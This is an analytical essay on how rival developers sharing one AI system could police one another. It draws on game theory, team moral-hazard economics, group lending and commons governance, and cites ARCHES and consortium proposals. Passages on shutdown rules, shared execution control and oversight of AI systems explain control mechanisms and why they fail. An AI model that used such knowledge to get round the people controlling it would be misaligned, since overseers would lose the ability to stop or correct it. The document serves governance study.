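# How developers who jointly control one AI system can oversee one another

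## What it means for several developers to control one AI system

Several organisations jointly control an AI system when they each own, host or steer part or all of it and none of them can take certain decisions about it alone. These organisations, here called partners, form a consortium under an agreement. Firms and states have shared satellites and financial networks on similar terms for decades. An AI system is harder to share than most of these because its most valuable part is a file. Anyone with a copy can run it somewhere else, and copying leaves no sign on the original. Each partner therefore needs a way to know that no other partner is secretly using, changing or copying the system, and a way to respond if one does.

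Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a venture that controls one AI system. The system runs on A's computers, which makes A the host. So far it has only answered questions in text. A now proposes letting it operate customers' computers, where it could open files, send messages and make payments. A expects new sales, and C supports the proposal. B sells to banks and wants six months of tests first. D is small and fears a scandal more than it wants the revenue. A and C together hold 60 per cent, and the developers' agreement determines whether that is enough to approve the change. But whether the agreement matters depends on whether A could make the change without approval, and whether B and D would find out.

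### What there is to control

A's proposal involves several separate powers. One is holding a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up the AI model and are set in training. Another is changing those weights through training, which A's engineers could do without anyone else holding a copy. A third is deployment, which means putting a particular version into use with particular tools attached. A might train the model to make payments but leave the payment tool disconnected, or it might connect the tool to the old model without any training. A veto over training alone would not prevent the second case.

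Access covers who may use the system, how much and with which safeguards, and who may read the records of that use. The developers also write a specification of how the system should behave, including what it should refuse, whose instructions take priority, and when it should ask before making a payment. Agreeing on the text achieves little unless the partners can also check that A's training follows it.

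*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how AI might endanger humanity, suggests that shutting down some systems might require the consent of every overseer, while for others any single overseer might order it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four partners, judging independently, recognises a real emergency four times in five and has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in any year. If all four must agree, they stop the system in 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of real emergencies. If any one may act, someone stops it in 99.8 per cent of them, but the yearly chance of a needless shutdown rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Real partners talk to one another, so their errors would not be independent, and the true figures for the two rules would be closer together.

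### Owning, operating and controlling

Owning a share of the system means having a claim on the asset and its proceeds. Operating it means running the machines, and controlling it means being able to decide what happens to it or to stop it. A developer can easily have one of these roles without the others. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI began to offer its models through the cloud service of its competitor Google, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal*. Google supplies infrastructure and access controls, and OpenAI still owns the models.

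Paying for a system does not give a developer control of it either. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collective arrangements, argues that if contributors pool computing power to train a model and someone then closes off access to the weights, the pool has "redistributed effort without redistributing power". B, C and D together own 60 per cent of the venture, but they have no control over the system if only A's administrators can reach the weights.

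A system's design can shift this balance. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems composed of many contributors' separate models, where a contributor can withdraw its own model and the operators can recombine the rest. This gives contributors leverage, although the researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally and state that they did not implement collective governance. With one large model, C cannot withdraw its contribution in this way once the model has been trained on its data.

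If A, which hosts the system, promises not to copy or alter it without a vote, the other developers can sue if A breaks the contract, but they may not be able to prevent or detect the breach. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems that apply here. The copy problem is that whoever receives information gains control over its use, generally with no technical limit. The edit problem is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. A could therefore run a private copy for its own products, or show B the approved version while customers use another. The paper observes that under an open-source licence, a developer may keep the right to take legal action, but this does not prevent misuse, and the developer may never learn of it.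 The same applies to a contract with A. Even a partner who wins in court cannot be certain that every copy has been deleted.

The contract is still useful because it defines what counts as a breach, and a host with a reputation and large assets has reason to keep its word if discovery is likely enough. OpenAI evidently trusts some mixture of contract and security well enough to sell through a rival's cloud. Misuse by A would be harder to detect, because its engineers work on the weights every day and misuse would look much like their ordinary work. That is why there is interest in technical limits that require several parties to approve a use before it can happen, for instance by splitting the weights so that no partner holds a whole copy.

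### Finding out, judging and stopping

People use monitoring, oversight and control almost interchangeably, and developers who do so in their agreement may promise one another things that nobody can do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish these terms for humans supervising AI, drawing on a 2017 review of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, which found the same confusion there. The definition of control they adopt is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight means watching over what others do without doing it oneself.

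The distinctions between monitoring, oversight and control also apply to partners who supervise one another. Monitoring is the narrowest of the three. B monitors A when it reads the records of A's training runs to find out what A has done. Oversight adds judgement and the power to respond, as when the partners' representatives decide that an unapproved run was a breach and suspend A's access. B has control if a new version of the system cannot start until B enters its own key.

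Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight largely by timing. Control operates before or during an event, while oversight operates afterwards or at the level of policy. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs some control to work through. If A connects the payment tool on Friday and the others can't review the decision until Monday, the weekend's payments will already have gone out. Oversight also requires understanding, because records are of little use to a reviewer who can't tell a routine training run from a suspicious one.

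Cullen and Brennan concluded that company boards cannot manage monitoring, oversight and control at once. A committee of executives that meets monthly probably can't either. It could delegate monitoring to an inspector, but the inspector would then know enough to misuse the system too, so someone would have to watch the inspector. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

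### Arrangements that resemble joint control

A simple test separates joint control from its neighbours. Can B stop A from giving this particular system the new capability?

Members of an industry standards body agree on common rules, but each still owns and runs its own systems, so they do not jointly control one. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch such a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

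Third-party testing lets outsiders learn about a system but gives them no say in decisions about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for external evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Such evaluators might learn more about a system than B knows about the one on A's computers. They could report a danger, but the developer would still decide what to do about it. The declaration that ten AI companies and six governments backed in November 2026 also leaves such decisions to each developer. Each company promised, for its own systems, to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut the systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

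A supplier's contract gives the customer choices, sometimes many. For example, a bank that uses OpenAI's models through Google Cloud can pick a model and decide which of its staff may use it. The bank's power over the supplier comes from being able to take its money elsewhere.

Federated governance is a related arrangement from the literature on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for several organisations that deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. That setting has many systems, and each organisation answers for its own. The paper also leaves aside failures that arise when a human party breaks the agreed rules, which are the failures B, C and D have to worry about.

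### The 2020 agenda

Critch and Krueger's ARCHES agenda discusses in some detail the idea that rivals might share control of one AI system. It uses the term multi/single delegation for the problem of several stakeholders delegating to a single system, and gives two reasons to solve it. First, if developers find a system hard to share, each has a motive to race to build it, because whoever finishes first decides how it is first used. Second, a single group may accept a risk to the public for the sake of its own goals. If a second group shares the decision, both groups can argue for public safety, but only the first would argue for its private goal.

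They proposed "shareable execution control", which gives each stakeholder control over some aspect of the system's execution. In their example, an Alpha Institute worries about the risks a Beta Institute might take, so Alpha gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology and receives similar control over Beta's use in return. The simplest mechanism they mentioned is a program that runs only after several users enter their passwords. They also suggested cryptographic methods of joint computation, and physically separating a system's components and distributing them among the stakeholders. These were untested ideas for future research. They acknowledged that the question of when shared governance works better than separate governance was beyond their scope.

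### Five failures

The most obvious risk to the venture is that one partner takes the system or secretly uses it. A is best placed to do this, but any partner whose staff can access the weights could.

Discovery takes effort, and the partners' interests diverge even when all of them are honest. An inspection that costs 3 units and saves the venture 6 is worth making, but B's share of the saving is 1.8 units, which is less than the inspection costs. B would rather C or D paid for it, and they have even less reason to.

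If the partners respond by giving everyone a veto, the venture may stall. Critch and Krueger point out that stakeholders might shut down their parts of a system so often that it would no longer be worth sharing, and that a malicious actor could abuse the ability to threaten a shutdown. Even without malice, D can use a veto over the payment tool to hold out for concessions that have nothing to do with payments.

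When partners get on well, a different danger is that all four collude against outsiders. They might fix prices or agree to keep quiet about a fault. Internal checks would not stop them, because every key holder has consented and the people harmed hold no key. ARCHES lists collusion among the pitfalls of collaborative governance and warns that sharing control may be hard to reconcile with antitrust law. IBTimes Australia reported that when the heads of the large AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, critics called their informal agreement a cartel.

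Finally, the system may do harm for which no partner feels responsible. Suppose it pays a customer's money into the wrong account. A ran the machines, but B approved the tests, C drafted the specification and D lost the vote. Each can blame another with some justification. A set of principles was launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic present. It includes the line that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). That line doesn't settle whether A's share is 40 per cent, like its stake, or much more because it hosted the system.

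Fixing one problem of joint control can worsen another. If changing the system requires a key from every partner, secret changes become harder, but deadlock becomes more likely. The safety argument for sharing control is also uncertain, because a second overseer may check the first or give it an excuse to be less careful. Critch and Krueger name diffusion of responsibility as a risk of involving more groups, but they do not establish which effect would be stronger.

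### How things stand in December 2026

No group of rival developers is known to jointly control a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint safety board, but only for models that OpenAI builds.

The closest case of joint ownership is Noetra, a Japanese company. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda led its founding, and each took a stake of more than 10 per cent, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. By July 2026 it had 44 investors and a research organisation centred on engineers on loan from its core members and other participating bodies, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The Japanese state is committing up to 1 trillion yen (about US$6.2 billion) over five years. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion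 AI initiative*, reports that the first payment is 387.3 billion yen and that further money depends on progress, which gives the government a way to influence the project too.

Noetra's models were still in development in July, so there is no record yet of how its owners behave once there is something worth taking. Noetra is also a single company, which its shareholders own together. Whether they jointly control the model depends on which decisions they have reserved for themselves and which they have left to management. The engineers on loan also matter, because they may take what they learn back to their employers.

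Research consortia have gone further in building models together. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 projects, includes OpenGPT-X, in which ten German research centres, universities and companies divided up the data filtering, training and evaluation. The partnership agreement in such projects typically specifies who has authority over what. A participant at one research institute said competing organisations had worked together through the institute because it could not favour any of them. This modestly supports using a neutral host in place of A. But these are open-model projects, so a partner has little reason to steal weights that anyone may download.

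## Checking whether the partners' stakes are large enough

Partners in a closed system have something worth stealing. Before they pay for inspectors or locks, they should work out whether each of them already gains more from being honest than from cheating.

Take a partner that is thinking of running a private copy of the system for its own products. If nobody finds out, it gains G, keeps its share of the venture and gets back any bond, meaning money it has deposited and will forfeit if the others find it in breach. If they do find out, it gets nothing from the breach and loses both the share and the bond. Write s for its share, V for the value of the whole venture, F for the bond and p for the detection probability. An honest partner ends up with sV + F. A dishonest one ends up, on average, with (1 − p)(G + sV + F). Honesty pays at least as well when

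p ≥ G / (G + sV + F)

G is the partner's gain from a breach minus any damage the breach does to its own share. With the venture worth 100 units and G at 60, A stays honest if the others would catch a breach at least 60 per cent of the time. D has only 10 units to lose, so the chance of catching it must be at least 86 per cent.

| Partner | Stake | p needed without a bond | p needed with a bond of 30 | Bond needed if p is 0.5 |
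|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 40 |
| D | 10 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 50 |
| A as host, with G = 150 | 40 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 110 |

The last row matters most. As host, A could do more with a breach than the others. If that raises its gain to 150 units, A needs closer watching than C, even though A owns twice as much of the venture. Giving the host a larger share doesn't solve this, because A's stake would have to be worth 100 units, the value of the whole venture, for a 60 per cent chance of detection to restrain it without a bond.

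Bonds help the small partners most but also burden them most, since a bond of 30 is three times D's stake. Four such bonds would tie up 120 units to protect a venture worth 100. The partners might do better to reduce G. If a neutral host ran the system and A's staff could no longer reach the complete weights, A's gain might fall back to 60, which would lower its required p from 0.79 to 0.60 without any bonds.

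Nobody knows G exactly, and A knows its own G better than B does. The partners can only work with a range, and they should probably plan for its upper end. Assuming that everyone gains equally is also a simplification. D may have less computing power to exploit a stolen copy, though it could sell the copy to someone with more.

### Gains that survive discovery

The formula assumes that a partner caught in breach keeps nothing. That may hold for a secret change to the deployed system, which the others can reverse. It is a poor assumption for copying, since a hidden copy may survive a court order. Let k be the fraction of the gain that a partner keeps after discovery. The condition becomes

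p ≥ G / ((1 − k)G + sV + F)

If A can keep half of its 60-unit gain, the p required without a bond rises from 0.60 to 0.86. For D the formula gives 1.5, so even certain detection would not deter it. If a partner keeps the entire gain, its stake and bond together must be worth more than that gain. The partners should work out k separately for each kind of breach, because an agreement that deters unauthorised changes may not deter theft.

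Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the reward for honesty. If the others wrongly condemn an honest partner with probability q, the required p rises to (G + q(sV + F)) / (G + sV + F). With a bond of 30 and a 10 per cent chance of a false verdict, A needs a p of 0.52 instead of 0.46. An honest A would also expect to lose 7 units through error, compared with 4 if there were no bond, so large penalties are attractive to honest partners only if the verdicts are reliable.

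### Who would do the watching

Raising p costs money, and the formulas so far do not specify who will pay. Suppose that an undetected breach destroys 50 units of the venture's value, and that one unit of monitoring effort raises p by 0.1. When a breach is under way, a unit of effort saves the venture 5 units of value on average. A's share of that is 2 units, B's is 1.5, C's is 1 and D's is 0.5. If a unit of effort costs 3 units of value, no partner will pay for it alone, because even A would save only 2.

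D is therefore the partner most tempted to cheat and the one with the least reason to watch the others. The problem is worse when A, the host, cheats, because A will not catch itself and the strongest remaining incentive to watch it is B's, at 1.5.

Joint funding removes the difficulty if the partners pay in proportion to their stakes. For a unit of effort that costs 3, A pays 1.2, B 0.9, C 0.6 and D 0.3, and each gains more than it pays. Honest partners will also agree on how much monitoring to buy, because each partner's share of the cost equals its share of the benefit. Under an equal split, D would pay 0.75 for a benefit of 0.5, so it would vote against it. A partner already planning a breach will oppose monitoring however the partners divide the bill, so they should fix the budget at the start, before anyone has a particular breach in mind.

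### Watching when nothing seems wrong

These gains arise only if a breach is under way. If the chance of one is 10 per cent, a unit of effort that would save 5 during a breach saves only 0.5 on average. Once the partners have behaved well for some years, the inspectors will look like a waste of money. Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control talks of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the models, which researchers have since applied to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

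In the simplest such game, A decides whether to break the rules and B decides whether to check. If B always checks, A complies. But if A always complies, B has no reason to check, and once B stops checking, A can gain by breaking the rules. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. Suppose a cheap check costs B 0.3 units and, as before, earns it 1.5 if a breach is under way. B is indifferent between checking and not checking when A breaches 20 per cent of the time, so the breach rate settles there. An inspector acting for the whole venture would count the full saving of 5, and the breach rate would settle at 6 per cent.

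In this game, a bond posted by A reduces how much checking is needed to deter A, so B checks less and A breaches as often as before. The breach rate depends only on B's payoffs, which the bond doesn't affect unless B collects it.

The inspector can solve this problem by announcing a level of checking that makes p slightly higher than A's threshold and then keeping to it. A's best choice is then to comply every time. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) calls this the inspector-leadership principle and extends it to inspections that can raise false alarms. B can't easily make such a promise on its own, because every quarter it could save money by quietly breaking it. The promise is more believable from a joint inspectorate with a fixed budget that it can't hand back. A also must not be able to see when the checking will end. If the agreement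 provides for a set number of inspections a year, A will know after the last one that it won't be inspected again that year.

### When only the joint result is visible

Sometimes the partners can see that the system has performed badly but not whose carelessness was responsible. Economists call this team production. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that it explains why firms have owners. Someone has to watch the team, and that person will watch properly if they keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. *Monitoring in Teams* (Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach, 2011) describes the theory as calling for a central agent with a concentrated claim on the profits. This arrangement would suit a consortium poorly, because if A became the supervisor and took the remaining profit, B, C and D would in effect be its suppliers, and joint control would end.

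Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that partners who divide all of their income among themselves can't avoid the problem by choosing a cleverer division. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that covers every rule for sharing out the whole income, including rules with sudden jumps. An example with four partners shows the main step. Suppose they are all doing the right amount of safety testing, so that skimping slightly would save any one of them about 1 unit and reduce the venture's income by about 1 unit. To deter a partner from skimping, the agreement must take at least 1 unit from it when the venture's income falls. But the partners don't know who skimped, so the agreement must take at least 1 unit from each of them. They can't all lose that much if they still divide everything that remains, because their losses would total at least 4 units while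 the venture's income has fallen by only about 1.

The partners can solve this problem if they are willing to let money leave the venture. Each could receive a fixed payment, larger than the cost of its effort, if the result reaches a target, and nothing if it falls short. A partner that skimps then loses its whole payment. In Holmström's view, this gives an outside party a role no partner can fill: "administering incentive schemes that do not balance the budget".

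Consortia can use this idea when they decide who receives forfeited stakes and bonds. If forfeits go to the other partners, B, C and D share 70 when they find A in breach (its stake of 40 plus its bond of 30), which gives them a motive to find it guilty. Sending the money to an outsider removes that motive, but Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal pointed out in 1984 that an outsider who profits when the team fails might pay a member to make it fail. The recipient should therefore be someone with no dealings with the system or its partners. The partners might also cancel the rule after missing a target, because all four would rather share the money than lose it.

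Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found a way to keep the money inside the team when its members dislike risk. His "massacre" contract punishes every member except one when the result is poor, and fear of that punishment keeps everybody working. It is hard to imagine four companies signing it, since three of them would pay for a fault they may not have caused. Large companies are also usually less averse to risk than the people in the model, so the threat would probably deter them less.

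These schemes also deal only with effort. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) also considers what one member knows and the others don't. Its example is professional cycling, where a team may spend the day working for a leader who is unwell without their knowing it. C might similarly know that the data it contributed is faulty. If C loses its payment when the joint result is poor, it has some reason to speak up early, but it may also hope that nobody notices.

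Penalising every partner for a poor result is a crude substitute for finding out who caused it. Good monitoring makes this unnecessary if the evidence distinguishes one partner's conduct from another's. Holmström showed in 1979 that a signal is worth using in a contract only if it carries information about the hidden action. Records that A could have edited before B saw them may fail this test, even if they are easy to collect.

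### Making partners liable for one another

Another way to make partners watch one another is to penalise each of them for the others' misconduct. The standard example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent small sums to groups of about five people and stopped lending to the whole group if one failed to repay. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, reported a default rate of about 2 per cent, against 60 to 70 per cent for some other lenders. His explanation was that neighbours can see whether a borrower has put the money into a safe project or a gamble, while a bank can't.

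In Stiglitz's model, two neighbours each guarantee part of the other's loan. Because each bears some of the cost if the other fails, gambling becomes less attractive to the pair, and the bank can safely lend them more. But the borrowers also take on a risk that the bank could bear more easily. Stiglitz proved that, for a small guarantee, the benefit of the larger loan outweighs the added risk.

Liability would also change the partners' incentives to monitor one another. Suppose that whenever an undetected breach causes damage, each innocent partner must also pay customers 10 units in compensation. A unit of monitoring effort then saves D 1.5 units instead of 0.5, and saves B 2.5 instead of 1.5. This gives D a real reason to watch A, but D could also lose 15 units through A's misconduct, which is more than its whole stake of 10.

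Two of Stiglitz's conditions are worth checking before anyone copies the scheme. The group must be small, because members of a large group leave it to others to watch their neighbours and bear the ill will that comes from reporting them. Four partners are few enough. Stiglitz also assumed that neighbours learn about each other with almost no effort because they live close together. B can't see into A's data centre in this way, and although liability gives B a reason to monitor A, it doesn't give B the information it needs to do so.

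In *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, Varian (1989) studied the same bank and compared a monitor who makes good conduct a dollar cheaper with one who makes bad conduct a dollar more expensive. The first is more useful, because making good conduct cheaper both discourages cheating and makes people more willing to take part. For a consortium, this supports giving A a quick, approved way to run internal experiments. If A can get permission within a day, it has less reason to run them secretly than if it has to wait for a monthly meeting.

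Varian also examined how groups choose their members. In his model, the bank interviews one member at random and rejects the whole group if that person is a bad risk. Members can usually recognise a bad applicant, but the applicant can bribe them to overlook the risk. They refuse only if a good project returns more than twice the loan. So partners who vote on admitting a fifth company should ask what else that company has promised each of them.

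### The Philippine trials

Group lending may have succeeded because of group liability, weekly meetings or careful bank staff. Gine and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, isolated the effect of group liability with two randomised trials at a bank in the Philippines. In the first, the bank removed group liability from a randomly chosen half of 169 existing lending centres. In the second, it randomly assigned 124 villages to loans with or without group liability. All borrowers in both trials met weekly.

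Removing group liability did not raise default in the short run or the long run. Borrowers in the first trial had already chosen one another under the old rules, which may have explained the result, but the second trial found the same for new groups. *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement*, Karlan and Giné's earlier account of the first trial, concluded that banks can monitor and enforce loans as well as peers can. Existing centres without group liability were also 13.7 percentage points less likely to dissolve, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. Bank officers in new areas were reluctant to open groups without group liability, even though defaults had not risen.

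This is good evidence that joint liability is not essential when a professional lender remains in charge. A consortium with a well-funded inspectorate could conclude that it doesn't need joint liability either, and it might then avoid driving D out with liabilities that D can't afford. But the bank knew at once when a borrower missed a payment, and an inspectorate won't know at once when a partner makes a secret copy. The trials tested what makes people repay a debt that the lender can see, so they provide little evidence about how to catch a secret copy.

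### Shared pastures, forests and laboratory games

Some groups have monitored themselves for centuries without a bank. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements for sharing pastures, forests and irrigation water with others that had failed. She drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted. The resource and its users are clearly defined, the rules suit local conditions, and users can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, people can settle disputes cheaply, and the government recognises the group's right to organise. Larger systems are built in layers out of smaller ones.

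Monitoring in her cases was often a by-product of the rules. Where farmers took water in turns, the next farmer was waiting by the channel and had good reason to notice if the previous turn ran over. A consortium could get the same benefit by scheduling training runs on shared machines one after another, so that B notices when A's run doesn't end. This would not work for copying, because A can take a copy of the weights without leaving the other partners with less.

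Ostrom's principles came from case studies, and later researchers tested the part about monitoring on more groups. *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), by Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom, examined 178 forest user groups. Those that regularly monitored and enforced their rules tended to have forests in better condition, even after accounting for how well organised the groups were, how much their members trusted one another and how much they depended on the forest. In 2010, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld combined an experiment with tree measurements for 49 groups in Ethiopia. Groups with more members who cooperated when others did had healthier forests, and patrolling appeared to be part of the reason. Neither study assigned monitoring at random, so some of the link could arise because groups with good forests have more to protect and therefore monitor more.

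Laboratory experiments can establish the direction of cause, although they are artificial. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) put people into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to a common pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the contributor 0.6. Over ten rounds, contributions fell towards zero. When members could see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce a free rider's income, contributions in stable groups rose until most people were giving nearly everything. People paid to punish free riders even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that the punisher would not benefit.

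That last finding suggests that B might police A even when its share of the benefit doesn't cover the cost. But it may not apply to developers, because players in these games saw one another's contributions exactly and for free, so p was in effect 1. Players could also act on their anger, whereas an executive has to justify the expense to shareholders. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter repeated the experiment in 16 cities in 2008, low contributors in some cities punished high ones, and cooperation gained little. A partner that the others have accused might likewise use an inspection to retaliate.

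Grosse and colleagues tested whether teams would choose a central monitor. Participants tried working without monitoring, with a central monitor who kept a fixed share of the output, and with members monitoring one another, then voted among the three. Most preferred to monitor one another, even though each was tempted to leave the job to somebody else. They turned to the central monitor when members gave in to that temptation. This fits an arrangement in which partners start with access to one another's records and hand the work to a paid inspectorate if nobody reads them. If breaches are secret, though, the partners may not notice that their own monitoring has failed.

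The companies in a consortium also differ from all these groups because a stake restrains the company that owns it, but not necessarily the company's staff. An engineer who copies the weights for a new employer has no share of V to lose. Each partner therefore has to control its own staff, and the others have to judge how well it does so.

### How long the future lasts

When people deal with each other repeatedly, as neighbours in a village do, they can cooperate even if they see one another's conduct only imperfectly, because they can judge a long record instead of a single event. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, proved this for the case where one party hires another. If the two deal with each other enough times, they can come very close to the best possible arrangement, and either one could gain only a small amount by departing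 from it.

A long record helps the others judge whether A is cheating. Suppose that A's logs contain something odd in 10 per cent of months if A is honest and in 40 per cent if A is cheating. If the others accuse A after one odd month, they will wrongly accuse an honest A 10 per cent of the time and still miss a cheating A 60 per cent of the time. If they wait two years and accuse A if at least six months were odd, both kinds of error fall to 3 or 4 per cent. This assumes that the months are independent, and the method only works against a breach that goes on for two years.

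Imperfect information causes losses even when everyone is honest. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed this in 1984 with a model of a cartel whose members could see the market price but not one another's sales. A low price could result from cheating or weak demand. To deter cheating, the cartel had to respond to low prices with a period of open competition, even though nobody in the model had cheated. Partners who suspend cooperation whenever the evidence looks bad will likewise sometimes lose its benefits when nobody has cheated.

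The partners' stakes depend on the profits they expect from the venture in future. A's stake of 40 units might consist of 4 units of profit a year, received indefinitely and discounted at 10 per cent. If A comes to believe that the venture will close in three years, its stake falls to about 10 units. The p that it needs then rises from 0.60 to 0.86, the same as D's, even though the agreement and the inspections haven't changed. AI models date quickly, so this could happen soon. The partners can slow the decline by extending shares to successor models, so that an owner of the present system also has a stake in the next one. They also need to repeat the calculation whenever the venture's prospects change, especially when a partner starts building a rival system.

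### A breach that wins everything

Deterrence fails if the gain is large enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Secretly improving the consortium's system could give A something close to that, or a permanent hold on a large market. If G is 600, deterring A requires a p of 0.94, and if G is 6,000, it requires 0.993. If p stayed at 0.60, deterring A would instead take bonds of 360 and 3,960 units respectively, and at some point the required bond would exceed any company's assets.

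Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that a partner loses its gain when it is discovered. A partner with a decisive lead would keep that lead after the others found out. It would also no longer need the venture, so losing its share would matter little, and it might be able to ignore a court that ordered it to forfeit its bond. In the formula, k would be 1 and the effective values of the stake and bond would be close to zero. Even certain detection would not deter A, and neither would the prospect of future cooperation, which it would no longer want.

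How far this applies to a real consortium depends on how A would gain its lead. Copying the current model would give A only what the partners already have together, and competitors outside the consortium may have something similar. A secretly improved version is more dangerous, especially if A could use it to build the next one faster. But training takes time and a lot of computing power. If the work takes six months and the others have a 30 per cent chance of noticing it in any month, there is an 88 per cent chance that they will notice before it is finished.

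That helps them only if they can also stop the run, and B cannot do that while A owns the machines and holds every key. So for a breach this large, the partners have to rely on measures that prevent its completion, such as the shared passwords and divided components that Critch and Krueger suggested.

A still wants the prize after a safeguard blocks it, so the safeguard has to work every time. If a safeguard fails in 1 per cent of attempts, the chance that it fails at least once in ten independent attempts is nearly 10 per cent. Detection is useful again here, because a partner that has tried and failed doesn't yet have its advantage and still has a stake and a bond that the others can take.

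## Dividing shares, votes and vetoes

The partners have to decide whether to take a stake or a bond from anyone, release a new version, admit a fifth company or pay for an inspector. Their agreement should settle in advance who takes part in these decisions, what earns a vote, how many votes each kind of decision needs and who can block it. These rules affect one another, and a rule meant to protect small partners can end up protecting only the largest.

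### Who gets in

A new member brings money and skills and leaves one fewer rival outside the project, but it also adds people who could leak the system. Much of the thinking about this trade-off comes from proposals for AI projects shared by countries, which face many of the same choices as companies.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that any country could join. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do almost any mental work people do. Only MAGIC would be allowed to build advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation. Every member would share the benefits, but only a small, vetted group of researchers would see the most advanced work. They proposed this arrangement to address the conflict they saw between including everyone and keeping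 the system secure.

The plan requires a large concession from a country that gives up its own programme and has nobody in the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that such countries would gain influence over the direction of AI, but they gave no voting rule for exercising it. They also set aside whether governments would agree to the ban. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations per training run. Just over two years later, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposed a limit of 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, so a membership rule that depends on a fixed number can quickly become outdated.

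*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a narrower partnership of "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing power that are too small to keep up alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Without the United States and China, no member need dominate the venture as A dominates the four-partner one. But the plan assumes, as one of its notes acknowledges, that members can go on buying American chips, so the United States could stop the project without having a vote in it.

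Admitting a member also changes each existing member's share of the votes. Suppose the four partners issue new shares to newcomers and reduce their own in proportion. A can block a two-thirds vote only while it holds more than a third of the votes, so it loses this veto once newcomers hold a sixth. A therefore has a reason to turn away a fifth company that B, C and D would welcome. Forethought would require a two-thirds vote to refuse an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules. In the four-partner venture, this would stop A from keeping a newcomer out on its own, but A could also block the vote to refuse an ally of its own, forcing the others to accept a company they distrust.

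### What earns a vote

Money is the easiest contribution to count. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could also contribute computing power, data or talent, and receive access and licensing rights to match. Someone must then value these contributions, and their value may change. Suppose that A contributed all of its 40 units as computing equipment, which then loses half its market value. If the partners revalue it, A holds 20 units out of 80, or 25 per cent, and can no longer block a two-thirds vote. If they don't, A keeps 40 per cent of the votes for equipment now worth half as much. Fixing the value on the day of delivery at least avoids arguing over it every year. Talent is even harder to price than equipment because engineers can resign.

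Votes can also follow use, so that whoever relies on the system most pays most and has the largest say. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, worked this way for decades. With AI, the risk is that A could increase its vote by sending more of its own work through the system. The partner with the most sales to protect would also have the most influence over safety tests. The partners could avoid this by charging for use but tying votes to capital alone.

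Developers could also sell votes on the stock market. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any single country. The host government would still regulate the companies. Bostrom's case is largely practical, since AI companies already raise money in roughly this way, company law is well tested, and nobody has to negotiate a treaty first.

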